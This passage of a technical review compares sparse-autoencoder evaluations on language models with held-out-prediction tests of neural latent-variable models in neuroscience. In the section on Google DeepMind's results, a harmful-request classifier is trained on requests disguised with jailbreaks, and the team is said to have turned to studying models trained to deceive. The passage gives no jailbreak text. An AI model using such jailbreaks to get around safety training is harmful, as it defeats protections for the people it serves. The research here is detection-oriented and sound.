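$$\text{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*(B \cup S)\big) - \text{AUC}_{\text{test}}\big(p^*(B)\big).$$

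With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAEs also gave no average advantage when the researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples or made one class rare. Flipping some of the training labels made validation scores unreliable, so the researchers compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression and found that the SAE probe did no better.

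They also tested eight datasets in which the test examples differed systematically from the training examples, and SAE probes often performed worse than logistic regression. In one, a single latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the texts into French, its AUC dropped to 0.64 because the latent did not fire on the French phrase. The latent is therefore a poor detector of living rooms, but not necessarily a false feature, since Gemma may well have a variable for the English phrase.

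Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on one dataset, using each latent's highest activation anywhere in the text instead of its activation on the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes performed best rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary methods still used only the last token. Kantamneni and colleagues then added a baseline that learned which tokens to attend to, and the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

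According to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the project, early gains for SAEs repeatedly vanished when the team worked harder on the baseline. Looking for a better baseline after every SAE win, without looking for a better SAE after every loss, would bias the comparison against SAEs. The team did put some effort into finding better SAEs, testing eight designs from the previous two years. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. The team says it "really wanted SAEs to win", so any bias against them is unlikely to have been deliberate.

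### Steering and AxBench

Steering means changing a model's output by editing its activations, for instance by adding a multiple of one latent's direction to them during generation. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other methods at steering and at detecting concepts, using two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The 500 concepts for each layer came from the published labels of the SAEs' own latents, so in principle every concept had a matching latent.

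For each concept, a language model wrote 72 texts that contained it, and the Gemma model under test supplied another 72 that did not. The supervised methods learned from these 144 examples. To test steering, the researchers had the model respond to everyday instructions while they pushed it towards the concept. Another language model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean

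$$\frac{3}{1/s_{\text{concept}} + 1/s_{\text{instruction}} + 1/s_{\text{fluency}}},$$

which is zero if any of the three is zero. These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a few added weights) | – | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.94 | 0.54 |
| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
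| SAE latent with the published label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE latent chosen with the 144 examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Word counts | 0.91 | – |

The low detection score for SAEs is mostly due to bad labels. When the researchers chose a latent using the 144 examples instead of the published description, the AUC rose from 0.70 to 0.92. Wu and colleagues attribute the SAEs' poor results partly to the automated labels, which tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

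The latents chosen using better labels scored slightly lower on steering than the old ones. The linear probe was nearly the best detector, yet it steered worse than an SAE. A direction can separate two groups of texts partly by cancelling out unrelated signals, so adding it to the activations may not add the concept. Prompting steered much better than the other methods, but language models are trained to follow prompts and not to respond to edited activations.

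### A partial rebuttal

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They matched latents to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball" or "alcohol", instead of using the published labels. For each of 11 forums, they kept up to 50 of the best-matching latent-tag pairs, excluding rare tags and latents with little effect on the model's output. They then steered Gemma-2-9B with these latents and scored the results as AxBench does.

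In one case, with the alcohol latent turned up, the model answered a question about how to say "good evening" in French with "Bonsoir" and a reminder to drink responsibly. That response scored 1.5 out of 2. Asked about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with the China latent turned up, the model described Beijing. That response scored zero because it did not address the question.

On several forums, the average steering score came close to AxBench's result for LoRA but stayed below prompting. Randomly chosen latents with their published labels did about as badly as in AxBench, so the improvement came from the new method rather than another difference in the set-up. When Jørgensen and Hansen used the latents their method selected but kept the published labels, steering still worked better than with random latents, so the choice of latents mattered as well as their descriptions.

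The comparison with LoRA is less convincing. LoRA's score comes from AxBench, whose concepts were different and often more awkward. Prompting scored higher on the new, simpler concepts than on AxBench's, and LoRA might have too. Wu and colleagues also sampled their latents at random, while Jørgensen and Hansen selected the ones that matched best. Their result shows that an SAE contains some latents that steer well, but someone with a particular concept in mind may not find one for it. They report that they could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with its SAEs.

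They also tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, and say that AxBench used one value for all latents. But Wu and colleagues' AxBench paper describes choosing a strength for each concept, so the separate tuning probably explains little of the improvement.

Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend using SAEs to control models in products, and they describe steering as a form of controlled damage. They consider steering useful in research, where it can confirm that a latent's label describes what the latent does rather than a quirk of the dataset that produced the label.

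### Google DeepMind's negative results

Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to have an advantage in recognising harmful requests of kinds that the classifier had not seen in training, so they chose this as their task. They disguised some of the training requests with jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. The final test used different datasets and jailbreaks, and included harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as one that quoted a harmful prompt but asked only for synonyms of its key words.

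A linear probe on the activations of Gemma 2 9B was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar kinds of request. No single SAE latent could fit even the training examples. About 20 latents together could, and they also worked on new requests of familiar kinds, but they did distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

The researchers also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations. This probe could use every direction in the reconstruction, so a shortage of latents cannot explain its errors. It still did significantly worse on the unfamiliar requests than the probe trained on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded some of the information in those activations.

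The SAE latents revealed accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless training requests, such as whether a request ended in brackets. The researchers removed these differences before the comparison. This slightly favoured the linear probe, which might otherwise have relied on them.

The team then gave basic research on SAEs lower priority "for the moment" and turned to topics such as comparing models and studying models that others had trained to deceive. The probing result alone would not have persuaded them, but Kantamneni and colleagues, AxBench and a study of removing knowledge from models had also produced negative results for SAEs. They argued that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat simple baselines.

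The strength of this argument depends on whether researchers tested SAEs in settings where they were likely to help. They made a reasonable effort, since both probing teams chose conditions they thought would suit SAEs. But all these tasks began with a concept somebody could already name.

### Concepts that nobody has named

*Position* (2025) makes that distinction its main defence of SAEs. A person supplies the concept in probing and steering, but other work aims to discover it, as when an auditor wants to know which factors bias a hiring model and has no list of candidates. Supervised probes can't be trained without labels, so their wins over SAEs are little evidence about which method is better for discovery. Smith and colleagues likewise still expect SAEs to help investigate strange behavior in models.

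In a dataset of human and ChatGPT writing, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that told the two apart with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts usually ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. In a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, they found another latent that fired on many ungrammatical sentences labeled "grammatical". A majority vote of three language models later differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000.

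Sharkey and colleagues describe what seems to be the same grammar latent as more accurate than the official labels, but in the published test it was only about as accurate as the labels overall. Its overall accuracy was also about equal to that of logistic regression. Since it did much better than logistic regression on the sentences with wrong labels, it must have done worse on the rest.

In both cases the researchers later found that plain logistic regression could expose the same flaw. For the ChatGPT data, they ran the classifier over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and saw that it also responded most to punctuation. This weakens the claim that discovering such flaws requires an SAE, although by then the researchers knew what to look for. A fairer test would give one group an SAE and another a simple classifier, have both examine datasets whose flaws they don't know, and count the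 flaws each group finds.

Kantamneni and colleagues also concede that SAEs have two advantages here. Many latents already have published descriptions, and people can examine each of the several latents in an SAE probe separately, while an ordinary classifier has only one direction to examine.

### Ordinary neurons as a baseline

By 2026, researchers were also disputing the original reason for using SAEs, which was that a network's own neurons seemed too tangled to study. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs allow smaller circuits than neurons do, where a circuit is a set of units that accounts for one behavior of the model. Arora and Wu had also led the work on AxBench.

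The behavior was choosing the right verb form, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". The researchers ranked units in Llama 3.1 8B by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the top ones, and set all the others to their average values. If $m$ is the model's average preference for the right form over the wrong one, a circuit $C$ has

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

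where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every unit at its average. A perfect circuit scores 1. Removing the circuit and keeping everything else should give a score of 0.

About 200 neurons came close to both ideals, and SAE latents needed about as many. Each layer's feed-forward block expands the activation into a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each and compresses the result. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because they used the compressed output, whose coordinates have no special meaning. Arora and colleagues used the numbers before compression, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They closed the remaining gap with a better estimate of each neuron's effect.

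In a second experiment, they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 influential neurons, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Five of the six groups changed the model's top answer when the researchers altered them. Picking neurons by their descriptions could lead researchers to find the explanation they hoped for, but the interventions provide a check on this.

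At least on simple grammatical tasks, these results mean that smaller circuits are no longer a reason to train an SAE. They don't show that neurons are as easy to interpret as SAE latents, since a neuron can matter for verb agreement and also respond to several unrelated things. SAE latents scored well above neurons on SAEBench's automated interpretation test, and Arora and colleagues admit that their circuits still contain too many neurons for a person to understand easily.

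### What a win or a loss implies

An SAE can recover a model's features perfectly and still be less useful for classification than a supervised probe. Suppose a model represents harmful requests with 50 features, for poisons, fraud, stalking and so on. Their directions are perpendicular, each harmful request activates exactly one of them at strength 1, all 50 are equally common, and harmless text activates none. A linear probe along the sum of the 50 directions outputs 1 for every harmful request and 0 for everything else, so it makes no mistakes. A probe limited to 20 latents of a perfect SAE misses 60% of the harmful requests. With all 50 latents, it would match the linear probe but could not beat it. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly note that even a model's true features might give a classifier only a mild advantage.

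This defence does not explain every case where SAEs lose to probes. In the example, the reconstruction contains all 50 features, so a linear probe trained on it would also be perfect. The DeepMind team's probe on the reconstruction was not perfect, which shows that their SAEs were incomplete, although the latents they did find could still be real features of the model. Probes also beat SAEs at first on planted data, but better SAEs later caught up, so the fault there was in the SAEs and not in the comparison. Nobody can separate these two causes as cleanly on a language model.

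Doing best on a downstream task also doesn't show that an SAE has found the model's own features. In AxBench, counting words detected concepts with an AUC of 0.91 without using the model's activations, so a high detection score can reflect the texts more than the model. Steering does depend on the model, but a wrong direction can steer well if it overlaps with the right ones. The merged French-legal direction from the earlier example would push a model towards French legal writing, even though the model has no such feature. Circuit tests have the same problem. In the verb experiment, neurons and SAE latents both gave small, faithful circuits for the same behavior, so finding such a circuit doesn't show which set of units, if either, is the model's own.

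Comparing SAEs with each other avoids one of these problems, because none of them saw the labels during training. But a better score is evidence of better recovery only if wrong features would have scored worse. Researchers can test this by scoring an SAE whose features they know to be wrong, as Korznikov and colleagues did with their partly random SAEs.

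## Held-out prediction as a test of neural latent-variable models

After spike sorting has identified when each neuron fired, neuroscientists often use latent-variable models to study what the neurons are doing together. These models describe the activity of a whole population with a hidden state. Researchers can't observe this state, so they judge a model mainly by how well it predicts the activity of neurons withheld from it. A model can't pass this test by copying its input, but simulations show that it can predict the withheld neurons well and still infer hidden activity that the simulated system never had.

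### What the models infer

A recording may contain hundreds of neurons, but their activity often follows a few shared patterns. A latent-variable model summarises these patterns in a latent state $z_t$, a short list of numbers that changes over time according to fixed rules. Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery*, write such a model as

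$$z_{t+1} = z_t + f(z_t), \qquad y_t = \exp g(z_t), \qquad x_t \sim \text{Poisson}(y_t).$$

The dynamics $f$ determine how the state changes from one moment to the next. The readout $g$ turns the state into a firing rate $y_t$ for each neuron, and the spike counts $x_t$ vary randomly around those rates. For example, when a monkey prepares to reach for something, the state might represent the planned direction, and the dynamics would carry the state from planning to movement.

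An electrode can't record the latent state directly, because the state summarizes the whole population, including neurons that the probe missed. The state also isn't unique. If someone applies any reversible transformation to $z_t$, such as doubling every number, and adjusts $f$ and $g$ to compensate, the model predicts exactly the same spikes. So even in a simulation, where researchers know the true states, they can only test whether one set of states, true or inferred, can be calculated from the other, usually by linear regression.

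### Tests on simulated dynamics

LFADS (latent factor analysis via dynamical systems) is a widely used model of this kind. Its core is a recurrent neural network, which computes each new state from the previous one. In the standard version, which *Improved interpretability in LFADS models using a learned, context-dependent per-trial bias* describes, an encoder reads all the spikes from a trial and infers the network's starting state and, optionally, a series of outside inputs $u_t$. The network then runs forward from there:

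$$s_t = \text{RNN}(s_{t-1}, u_t), \qquad z_t = W s_t + b, \qquad y_t = \exp(V z_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the network's full state, and $z_t$ is a smaller set of factors that determine the firing rates. Training adjusts the encoder and the network together so that the recorded spikes are probable under those rates.

Researchers have often tested such models on simulated systems with known equations. A common choice is the Lorenz attractor, a set of three equations whose solution loops around two centres and switches between them unpredictably. *Improved inference of latent neural states from calcium imaging data* uses it to test a version of LFADS for calcium imaging, which measures neurons' activity through fluorescence. The researchers generated a path through the Lorenz system's three-dimensional space, converted each point into firing rates for simulated neurons, and drew random spikes from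 those rates. They could then compare the model's inferred states with the true path.

Such a test can show that a model fails on easy data, but it makes many assumptions. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026) points out that systems like the Lorenz attractor receive little or no outside input, whereas a brain area constantly receives signals from the senses and from other areas. These systems also don't perform any task, so recovering their equations doesn't show that a model could recover a computation. In the calcium imaging test, the simulated neurons converted states into firing rates by the same kind of rule that LFADS assumes. As with simulated spike recordings, a good score may depend on how closely the data matches the method's assumptions.

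### The Neural Latents Benchmark

Real recordings avoid these assumptions, but they come without true latent states. In *Neural Latents Benchmark '21*, Pei, Ye and colleagues (2021) therefore scored models on how well they predicted real spikes. They saw this as a way to compare models with very different structures, since many descriptions of the same activity can seem equally correct. The benchmark uses four main datasets, all recorded from monkeys. The last two columns of the table give the main score for two of the five methods they tested:

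| Dataset | Brain area | Task | Neurons | Smoothed spikes | AutoLFADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC_Maze | Motor and premotor cortex | Reaching around barriers on a screen | 182 | 0.211 | 0.346 |
| MC_RTT | Motor cortex | Continuous reaching to random targets | 130 | 0.147 | 0.192 |
| Area2_Bump | Somatosensory cortex | Reaching, with unexpected bumps to the arm | 65 | 0.154 | 0.259 |
| DMFC_RSG | Dorsomedial frontal cortex | Reproducing a time interval | 54 | 0.120 | 0.181 |

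The first method blurs each neuron's spikes over time, and AutoLFADS is LFADS with an automatic search for good settings. In the MC_Maze dataset, the monkey plans each reach in advance, so the activity during the movement is largely predictable from the activity before it. In Area2_Bump, a model has to handle bumps that can't be predicted from earlier activity.

The main score is called co-smoothing. During training, a model sees all the neurons. During testing, it sees only some of them, the held-in neurons, and must predict the firing rates of the others over the same period. With $\lambda$ for the predicted rates, $\bar\lambda$ for each held-out neuron's average rate and $\hat y$ for the spikes it really fired, the score is

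$$\text{bits per spike} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{sp}} \log 2}\Big(\mathcal{L}(\lambda; \hat y) - \mathcal{L}(\bar\lambda; \hat y)\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the Poisson log-likelihood, summed over held-out neurons and time bins, and $n_{\text{sp}}$ is the number of spikes. A model that always predicts the average rate scores 0.

If a held-out neuron fires at a constant rate in half of the time bins and is silent in the rest, a model that predicts its rate exactly scores 1 bit per spike, because the predicted rate in the active bins is twice the average, which makes each spike twice as probable. If the neuron instead fires three times as often in one half as in the other, a model that predicts both rates exactly scores only 0.19 bits per spike. The best possible score therefore depends on how much the neurons' rates vary, which makes scores from different datasets hard to compare.

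Pei and colleagues added three secondary measures. One tests whether a simple linear decoder can predict behavior, such as the speed and direction of the monkey's hand, from the inferred rates. Another compares the rates with each neuron's average response to repeated trials of the same kind. The third tests how well the model predicts all neurons at later times, which makes sense only if no unpredictable input arrives in between.

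On MC_Maze, the measures mostly ranked the methods in the same order, which Pei and colleagues take as support for co-smoothing. But when they blurred the rates from AutoLFADS over time, its co-smoothing score fell while its prediction of hand velocity improved. Gaussian process factor analysis (GPFA), an older method, also scored lower on co-smoothing than simple blurring (0.187 against 0.211) but predicted hand velocity slightly better.

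Agreement between these measures is weak evidence about the latent states, because all four assess only the predicted firing rates, which were all that entrants submitted. If a model's latent state contained activity that did not affect those rates, no score in the benchmark could detect it. Pei and colleagues called better ways to evaluate latent states an important goal for later work.

The benchmark has nevertheless been very influential. According to the Neural Latents Benchmark website, it received hundreds of submissions before it stopped accepting them in January 2026. *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026), a survey from that June, still describes it as foundational. The organisers have since released the previously private test data, which lets anyone score a model themselves but also makes overfitting easier.

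### Good predictions from the wrong states

Dabholkar and Barak (2024), in *When predict can also explain*, tested whether good co-smoothing guarantees correct latent states. They generated data from a hidden Markov model, a system that moves at random between a few states. Theirs had four states and nearly always moved through them in a fixed cycle. In each state, every simulated neuron had its own fixed probability of firing.

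They then trained 400 other hidden Markov models, with 4 to 15 states each, on 2,000 trials from this source. Training used data from all the neurons, but during testing the models received data from only 20 and predicted the activity of 50 others. All 400 predicted well, and larger models tended to do slightly better.

For each fitted model, Dabholkar and Barak measured two decoding errors, one for predicting the source's state from the fitted model's state at the same moment, and one for predicting the fitted model's state from the source's. Since a model assigns a probability to each of its states, each error was the average difference between the predicted and actual probabilities.

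Decoding the source worked about equally well from every fitted model, and the small differences closely followed the models' co-smoothing scores. Decoding in the other direction, from the source to the fitted models, worked well for some models and badly for others, with little relation to co-smoothing. The fitted models therefore contained the true states, but many also contained something that was not in the source.

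For example, suppose the source has states A and B, and a fitted model has states A1, A2 and B. A1 and A2 produce the same activity, but the model uses A1 at the start of a trial and A2 later. The fitted model's state determines the source's state, because A1 and A2 both correspond to A. But knowing only that the source is in A isn't enough to tell whether the fitted model is in A1 or A2.

Dabholkar and Barak examined two of their fitted models, both of which contained the source's four-step cycle. One had ten states but rarely entered the six outside the cycle. The other had eight states and often started outside the cycle, then moved into it along an extra branch. A neuroscientist might interpret that branch as a preparation phase, although the source had none. The extra states didn't harm the eight-state model's predictions because they gave each neuron about the same firing probability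 as the true states did. Having too many states was not enough to cause the problem, since the ten-state model was more accurate.

This is a counterexample, like the four-feature model that revealed absorption in SAEs. It shows that predicting held-out neurons well doesn't guarantee the right dynamics, but it doesn't show how often models of real brains go wrong this way. The experiment is convincing on the first point because the conditions were so favourable, with a simple source, fitted models from the same family as the source, and plenty of data. Dabholkar and Barak found the same asymmetry with a second kind of source, whose states were continuous.

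### Few-shot co-smoothing

As a remedy, Dabholkar and Barak propose few-shot co-smoothing, a second test for models that already predict well. They freeze the trained model and use only $k$ trials to fit a new readout from its latent states to another group of neurons. They repeat this with different sets of $k$ trials and average the scores.

A two-state example shows why a small $k$ exposes redundant states. Each trial has two time steps, and an output neuron fires with probability $B$ at each. One fitted model gives its two states equal probability at both steps, so it behaves as if it had a single state. The other model is always in state 1 at the first step and state 2 at the second. With unlimited data, both models would learn to predict the same firing probability, $B$, at both steps.

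Now suppose there are only $k$ trials, and the neuron fires on $C_1$ of them at the first step and on $C_2$ at the second. The first model can combine both steps in one estimate, but the second must estimate each state's output separately:

$$\hat B = \frac{C_1 + C_2}{2k} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \hat B_1 = \frac{C_1}{k}, \quad \hat B_2 = \frac{C_2}{k}.$$

All three estimates are right on average, but $\hat B_1$ and $\hat B_2$ each use half as much data, so their variance is $B(1-B)/k$ instead of $B(1-B)/(2k)$. With $B = 0.3$ and six trials, the typical error is 0.19 for the model with redundant states and 0.13 for the model without them. Over both time steps, the expected loss in log-likelihood is about $1/k$ with redundant states and $1/(2k)$ without. The difference is 0.08 at $k = 6$ but less than 0.001 at $k = 600$, so a test with plenty of data would not detect it.

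The 400 fitted models behaved as predicted. Among those with co-smoothing scores close to the source's, models that scored higher with six trials tended to have lower error when decoded from the source. Dabholkar and Barak also made ordinary co-smoothing harder by giving the models only five input neurons instead of 20. All the scores fell, but they still didn't separate the accurate models from the others.

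Few-shot prediction favors simpler models, however, and a simpler model isn't always more accurate. A brain might use two states that look identical in the recorded neurons. A model that merged them would need less data to fit a new readout, so it could outperform a model that correctly kept them apart, as long as merging them didn't harm ordinary co-smoothing. The same problem arises in the earlier example of 50 separate features for harmful requests, because a classifier built on the true features would need examples of every kind of request.

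### Checks on real recordings

Dabholkar and Barak then trained 200 LFADS models and 120 STNDT models, which are transformers, on the MC_Maze recordings. They kept only the models with nearly the best co-smoothing for their type.

Since the true states are unknown here, they compared the models with one another. If all good models contain the true states and each adds different extra ones, then the more extra states a model has, the harder it should be to decode from the other models, which don't share them. The average error when decoding a model from the others is therefore a rough measure of how many extra states it has. Among the hidden Markov models, where the true states were known, this measure agreed closely with the true error.

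For both LFADS and STNDT, models with higher few-shot scores were easier to decode from the other models. Ordinary co-smoothing scores showed no such relation. The LFADS model that was easiest to decode had a co-smoothing score of 0.3647 and the hardest had 0.3643, a difference too small to guide a choice between them.

These results support the new test, but less strongly than the simulations do. If every model contains the same spurious feature, each can be decoded from the others and the feature looks genuine, just as a merged unit looks trustworthy when every spike sorting program merges the same neurons. Dabholkar and Barak reduced this concern by pooling 75 LFADS and 40 STNDT models. Models that were hard to decode from their own type were also hard to decode from the other type, so the result doesn't depend on quirks of one design.

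Both measures also rely on simple readouts from the latent state, so a model that represented the right information in a strongly curved form could do badly on both without having invented anything. In the few-shot test, scores on real data with 32 trials or fewer were worse than those from predicting each neuron's average rate, so Dabholkar and Barak used 128 trials. They chose this number and another setting partly because these values spread the models' scores apart, and they say that researchers would have to choose both again for every dataset. They tested only one of the benchmark's datasets, and reused its held-out neurons instead of finding new ones for the few-shot readout.

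### Why models invent latent activity

In 2023, Versteeg and colleagues traced a similar problem to the readout. A readout is injective if different latent states always produce different firing rates. If it isn't, part of the latent state can change without affecting the firing rates predicted at that moment. A model can then use this part freely, for example to store information that improves later predictions. The hidden Markov model with the extra branch had the same flaw, because several of its states produced the same output.

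They simulated 12 neurons driven by the Arneodo system, a three-dimensional chaotic system, and fitted models with three kinds of readout. Two were common choices, a linear map and a small neural network. The third, used in a model they call ODIN, was approximately injective. To measure invented activity, they used linear regression to predict the inferred states from the true ones and reported the share of variance explained, which they call State $R^2$. Decoding in this direction failed for many of Dabholkar and Barak's models.

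When the models had the correct number of dimensions, three, State $R^2$ was 0.93 for ODIN, 0.89 for the neural network readout and 0.70 for the linear readout. With more dimensions, State $R^2$ fell rapidly for the neural network readout but stayed high for ODIN. ODIN's tolerance of extra dimensions matters because nobody knows the correct number for a brain. A different injective readout gave results similar to ODIN's, which is good evidence that injectivity explains ODIN's advantage.

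In another simulation, a linear readout was the correct choice, but models with one still reconstructed the activity best when they had more than three dimensions. In the ten-dimensional models, about six dimensions had no effect on the predicted rates. Choosing the model with the best reconstruction would therefore have added unnecessary dimensions.

The same choice arises with real data. On MC_Maze, ODIN with ten dimensions had a co-smoothing score of 0.333, compared with 0.237 for AutoLFADS and 0.204 for GPFA at the same size. But AutoLFADS with 100 dimensions scored higher than ODIN, so it would rank first by co-smoothing. The simulations give a reason to distrust the larger model's latent states, but they don't show that its extra dimensions are false, since motor cortex may well have more than ten.

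### Benchmarks with both known states and prediction

Researchers now often use both kinds of test. For example, *Computation-Aware Kalman Filtering with Model Selection for Neural Dynamics* (Huml, Wenger and Cunningham, 2026) reports results on synthetic data and real recordings. The Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit, published in October 2026, goes further by calculating prediction scores on data whose latent states are known, which shows directly what those scores measure.

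Its simulated data comes from artificial networks trained to perform tasks. In one task, a network must remember whether the last pulse on each of three channels was positive or negative. In another, it controls a simulated arm. Unlike the networks in InterpBench, these were not trained to implement a particular solution, but researchers can read every unit's activity and so know the states exactly. They convert this activity into firing rates for simulated neurons and draw random spikes from those rates.

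For the three-channel memory task, Versteeg and colleagues fitted 35 models with 2 to 64 dimensions. Co-smoothing closely tracked how well a model captured the neurons' true firing rates, which is what it is meant to measure. But State $R^2$ declined as the models grew. The largest models contained features that were absent from the true activity, while the smallest missed some that were present.

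They also tested cycle-consistency, a score for detecting invented activity without knowing the true states. It measures how well the inferred latent states can be recovered from the predicted firing rates, and it falls when part of the state has no effect on the rates. Across the 35 models, it agreed closely with State $R^2$, but it can miss invented activity that changes the rates only very slightly. *A Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making* (2025), a thesis that builds on an earlier version of the toolkit, found both scores reliable only for models with few dimensions. In its simulations, models could also fit the data without preserving the source's characteristic timescales.

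In a task modelled on the hippocampus, choosing the model with the best prediction score would have led to the wrong conclusion about how the source network stored a memory. The network remembered which of two signals it had received by shifting the timing of an oscillation. When Versteeg and colleagues gave LFADS a larger latent state, its fit to the true firing rates rose from 0.68 to 0.77, while State $R^2$ fell from 0.97 to 0.92. Although that drop was small, the network now appeared, from the inferred states, to store the memory in its average level of activity, which is a different mechanism.

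A model that also has to infer its inputs can recover the correct latent states and still get the dynamics wrong. In the three-channel task, the source holds a memory by settling into one of eight stable states, and input pulses move it between them. Some LFADS models followed the true path almost perfectly without having any of these stable states, because their inferred inputs pushed the state to the right place and held it there. These models can score well on both co-smoothing and cycle-consistency, and only a comparison with the true inputs revealed the error. Versteeg and colleagues have no equivalent check for real recordings, and expect a solution to require recordings from several brain areas and experiments that disturb the activity.

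*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (2026) describes a test of this kind. The model receives only the activity recorded before the experimenters stimulate the brain. It infers a starting state, then predicts all later activity from its own dynamics, with no further observations to correct it. This is harder than predicting the activity of missing neurons from others recorded at the same time, because the predictions of a model with the wrong dynamics should drift away from the data. But the test compares only predicted and recorded activity, so it can't detect latent activity that never affects the recorded neurons. The researchers therefore score the latent states separately where the true states are known.

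## Checking the task metrics themselves

Neuroscientists learned what co-smoothing misses by computing it for models whose latent states they could compare with the true ones. SAE scores need similar checks, and several groups have run them since 2025. They scored SAEs that should fail, repeated training runs and evaluations with new random seeds, and used data with planted features to compare scores with known SAE quality. Several popular measures did badly, although some of the checks are weaker than they first appear.

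### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues trained their partly random SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They used three handicapped designs, each with 73,728 latents:

- The frozen decoder keeps every latent's direction at its random starting value. Only the encoder learns.
- The frozen encoder keeps its random starting weights, which largely settle the inputs on which each latent fires. Only the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.
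- The soft-frozen decoder can move its directions a little. After each training step, the program pulls back any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting value has fallen below 0.8.

These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds:

| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
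| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The paper's main comparisons are 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Each compares the trained SAE with the handicapped SAE that did best on that measure. No single handicapped design matched the trained SAE on all three. The frozen decoder had the best probing score of the handicapped SAEs but reached only 0.55 on causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder nearly tied with the trained SAE on the other two measures but scored 0.66 on probing.

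The near-ties show that a good score doesn't imply that an SAE has learned features. The SAE that scored 0.69 on probing had random directions, but a researcher who saw only that score might have concluded that it had found directions for professions and languages. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match almost any concept by chance. They call their results a critique of evaluation methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

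The results also don't show that trained and handicapped SAEs are equally good. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With three seeds per SAE, a moderate difference can easily fail to reach significance. The probing gap was also wider at layer 19 of Gemma, where the trained JumpReLU SAE scored 0.81 and the best handicapped version scored 0.74.

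Some of the ties between trained and random SAEs in causal editing are weak evidence about the quality of their features. At layer 19 and on Llama, every SAE, trained or random, scored between about 0.48 and 0.53. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5 on RAVEL, because it would leave the other facts unchanged. When trained SAEs barely beat that baseline, the test can't be used to distinguish good features from random ones.

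### How much a nearly frozen decoder can learn

A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value $w_0$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any unit vector perpendicular to $w_0$. If $u$ lies along one of the model's features, the latent has a cosine of 0.6 with that feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the latent can go from having no relation to the feature to pointing substantially towards it.

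Several such latents can together approximate the feature better than one can. If four of them share the same $u$, have unrelated starting directions and fire equally strongly, their learned parts add up to 2.4 and their random parts to only about 1.6. Their sum then has a cosine of 0.83 with the feature. Korznikov and colleagues correctly put the chance that any latent can reach a given feature's exact direction below $10^{-315}$, but an SAE can represent a feature usefully without reaching its exact direction.

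Their results suggest that this small freedom matters. When they tightened the limit to a cosine of 0.95, which leaves room for a learned part of only 0.31, the SAE still scored 0.68 on causal editing and explained 69% of the variance. With the same kind of starting directions completely frozen, it scored 0.56 and explained 43%. Allowing the small movement closed about three quarters of the gap between the frozen and trained SAEs in causal editing, and about 60% of the gap in explained variance. A soft-frozen decoder is therefore a poor model of an SAE that has learned nothing.

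Probing and automated interpretability have a different problem. They depend only on when latents fire, so they don't test the decoder. Chanin confirmed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a public Gemma SAE among its latents. The five-latent probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857, and the interpretability score stayed at 0.790. Freezing the decoder can affect these scores only indirectly, by changing what the encoder learns in training.

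For probing and interpretability, the frozen encoder is the stricter control, and it did clearly worse. It scored 0.64 against 0.72 on probing with one latent and 0.73 against 0.85 with five. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. The near-ties on these measures thus came from SAEs whose encoders were trained without constraints.

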